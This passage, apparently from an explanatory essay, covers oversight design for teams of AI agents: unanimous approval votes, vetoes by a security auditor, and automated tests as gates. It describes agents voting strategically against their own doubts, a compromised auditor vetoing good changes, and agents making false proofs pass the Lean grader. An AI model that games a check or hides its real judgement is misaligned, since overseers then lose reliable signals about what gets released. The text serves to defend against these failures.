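Even secret votes may not reflect what each voter thinks. *Social Choice Theory* describes how this can happen when voters consider the cases in which their vote would matter. If a release needs all ten approvals, one agent's rejection changes the result only when the other nine approve. An agent might reason that nine approvals are better evidence than its own doubts, and approve as well. If every agent did this, a unanimous vote would mean very little. The company could reduce the risk by asking agents for their own judgement and not telling them the threshold.

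A veto makes an agent much more powerful than those without one. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs the support of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. If everyone else voted at random, a permanent member's vote would decide the result 2.6% of the time and a non-permanent member's 0.26%, according to Heilman.

In the irreversible example, suppose the company adds an independent security auditor with a veto. The auditor rejects 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones. With a threshold of seven for the other ten agents, the expected cost falls to $450, compared with $636 for the best threshold without a veto. But if an attacker controls the auditor and vetoes only good changes, the cost rises to $1,941. The veto is therefore worth having only if the auditor has less than about a 12% chance of being compromised. The company could limit the damage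 by requiring the auditor to support each veto with evidence that others can check, such as a failing test. However, an honest auditor might then be unable to stop a change that looks dangerous for reasons it can't yet prove.

### Replacing a vote with a check

Some questions don't need a vote because they can be checked directly. In Li and Hai's code-review task, models judged 357 short programs, 157 of which had a planted fault that made them fail an official test. Running the tests would have caught every planted fault, however many models missed it. The company can likewise have a script confirm that a release matches its fingerprint, or restore a second copy of a backup before anyone deletes the first.

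A test catches only the problems it covers, though. Li and Hai chose faults that the official tests could detect, whereas an attacker would look for one that they couldn't. The check can also be flawed, as DeepMind's agents found when they made false proofs pass the Lean grader. An attacker who finds such a flaw can exploit it every time without winning any votes. The company should keep its tests where the proposer can't edit them, and the gate should run them itself instead of accepting an agent's report that they passed. If a release might cause harm that the tests don't cover, the agents should still vote on whether to approve it, but only after it passes the tests.
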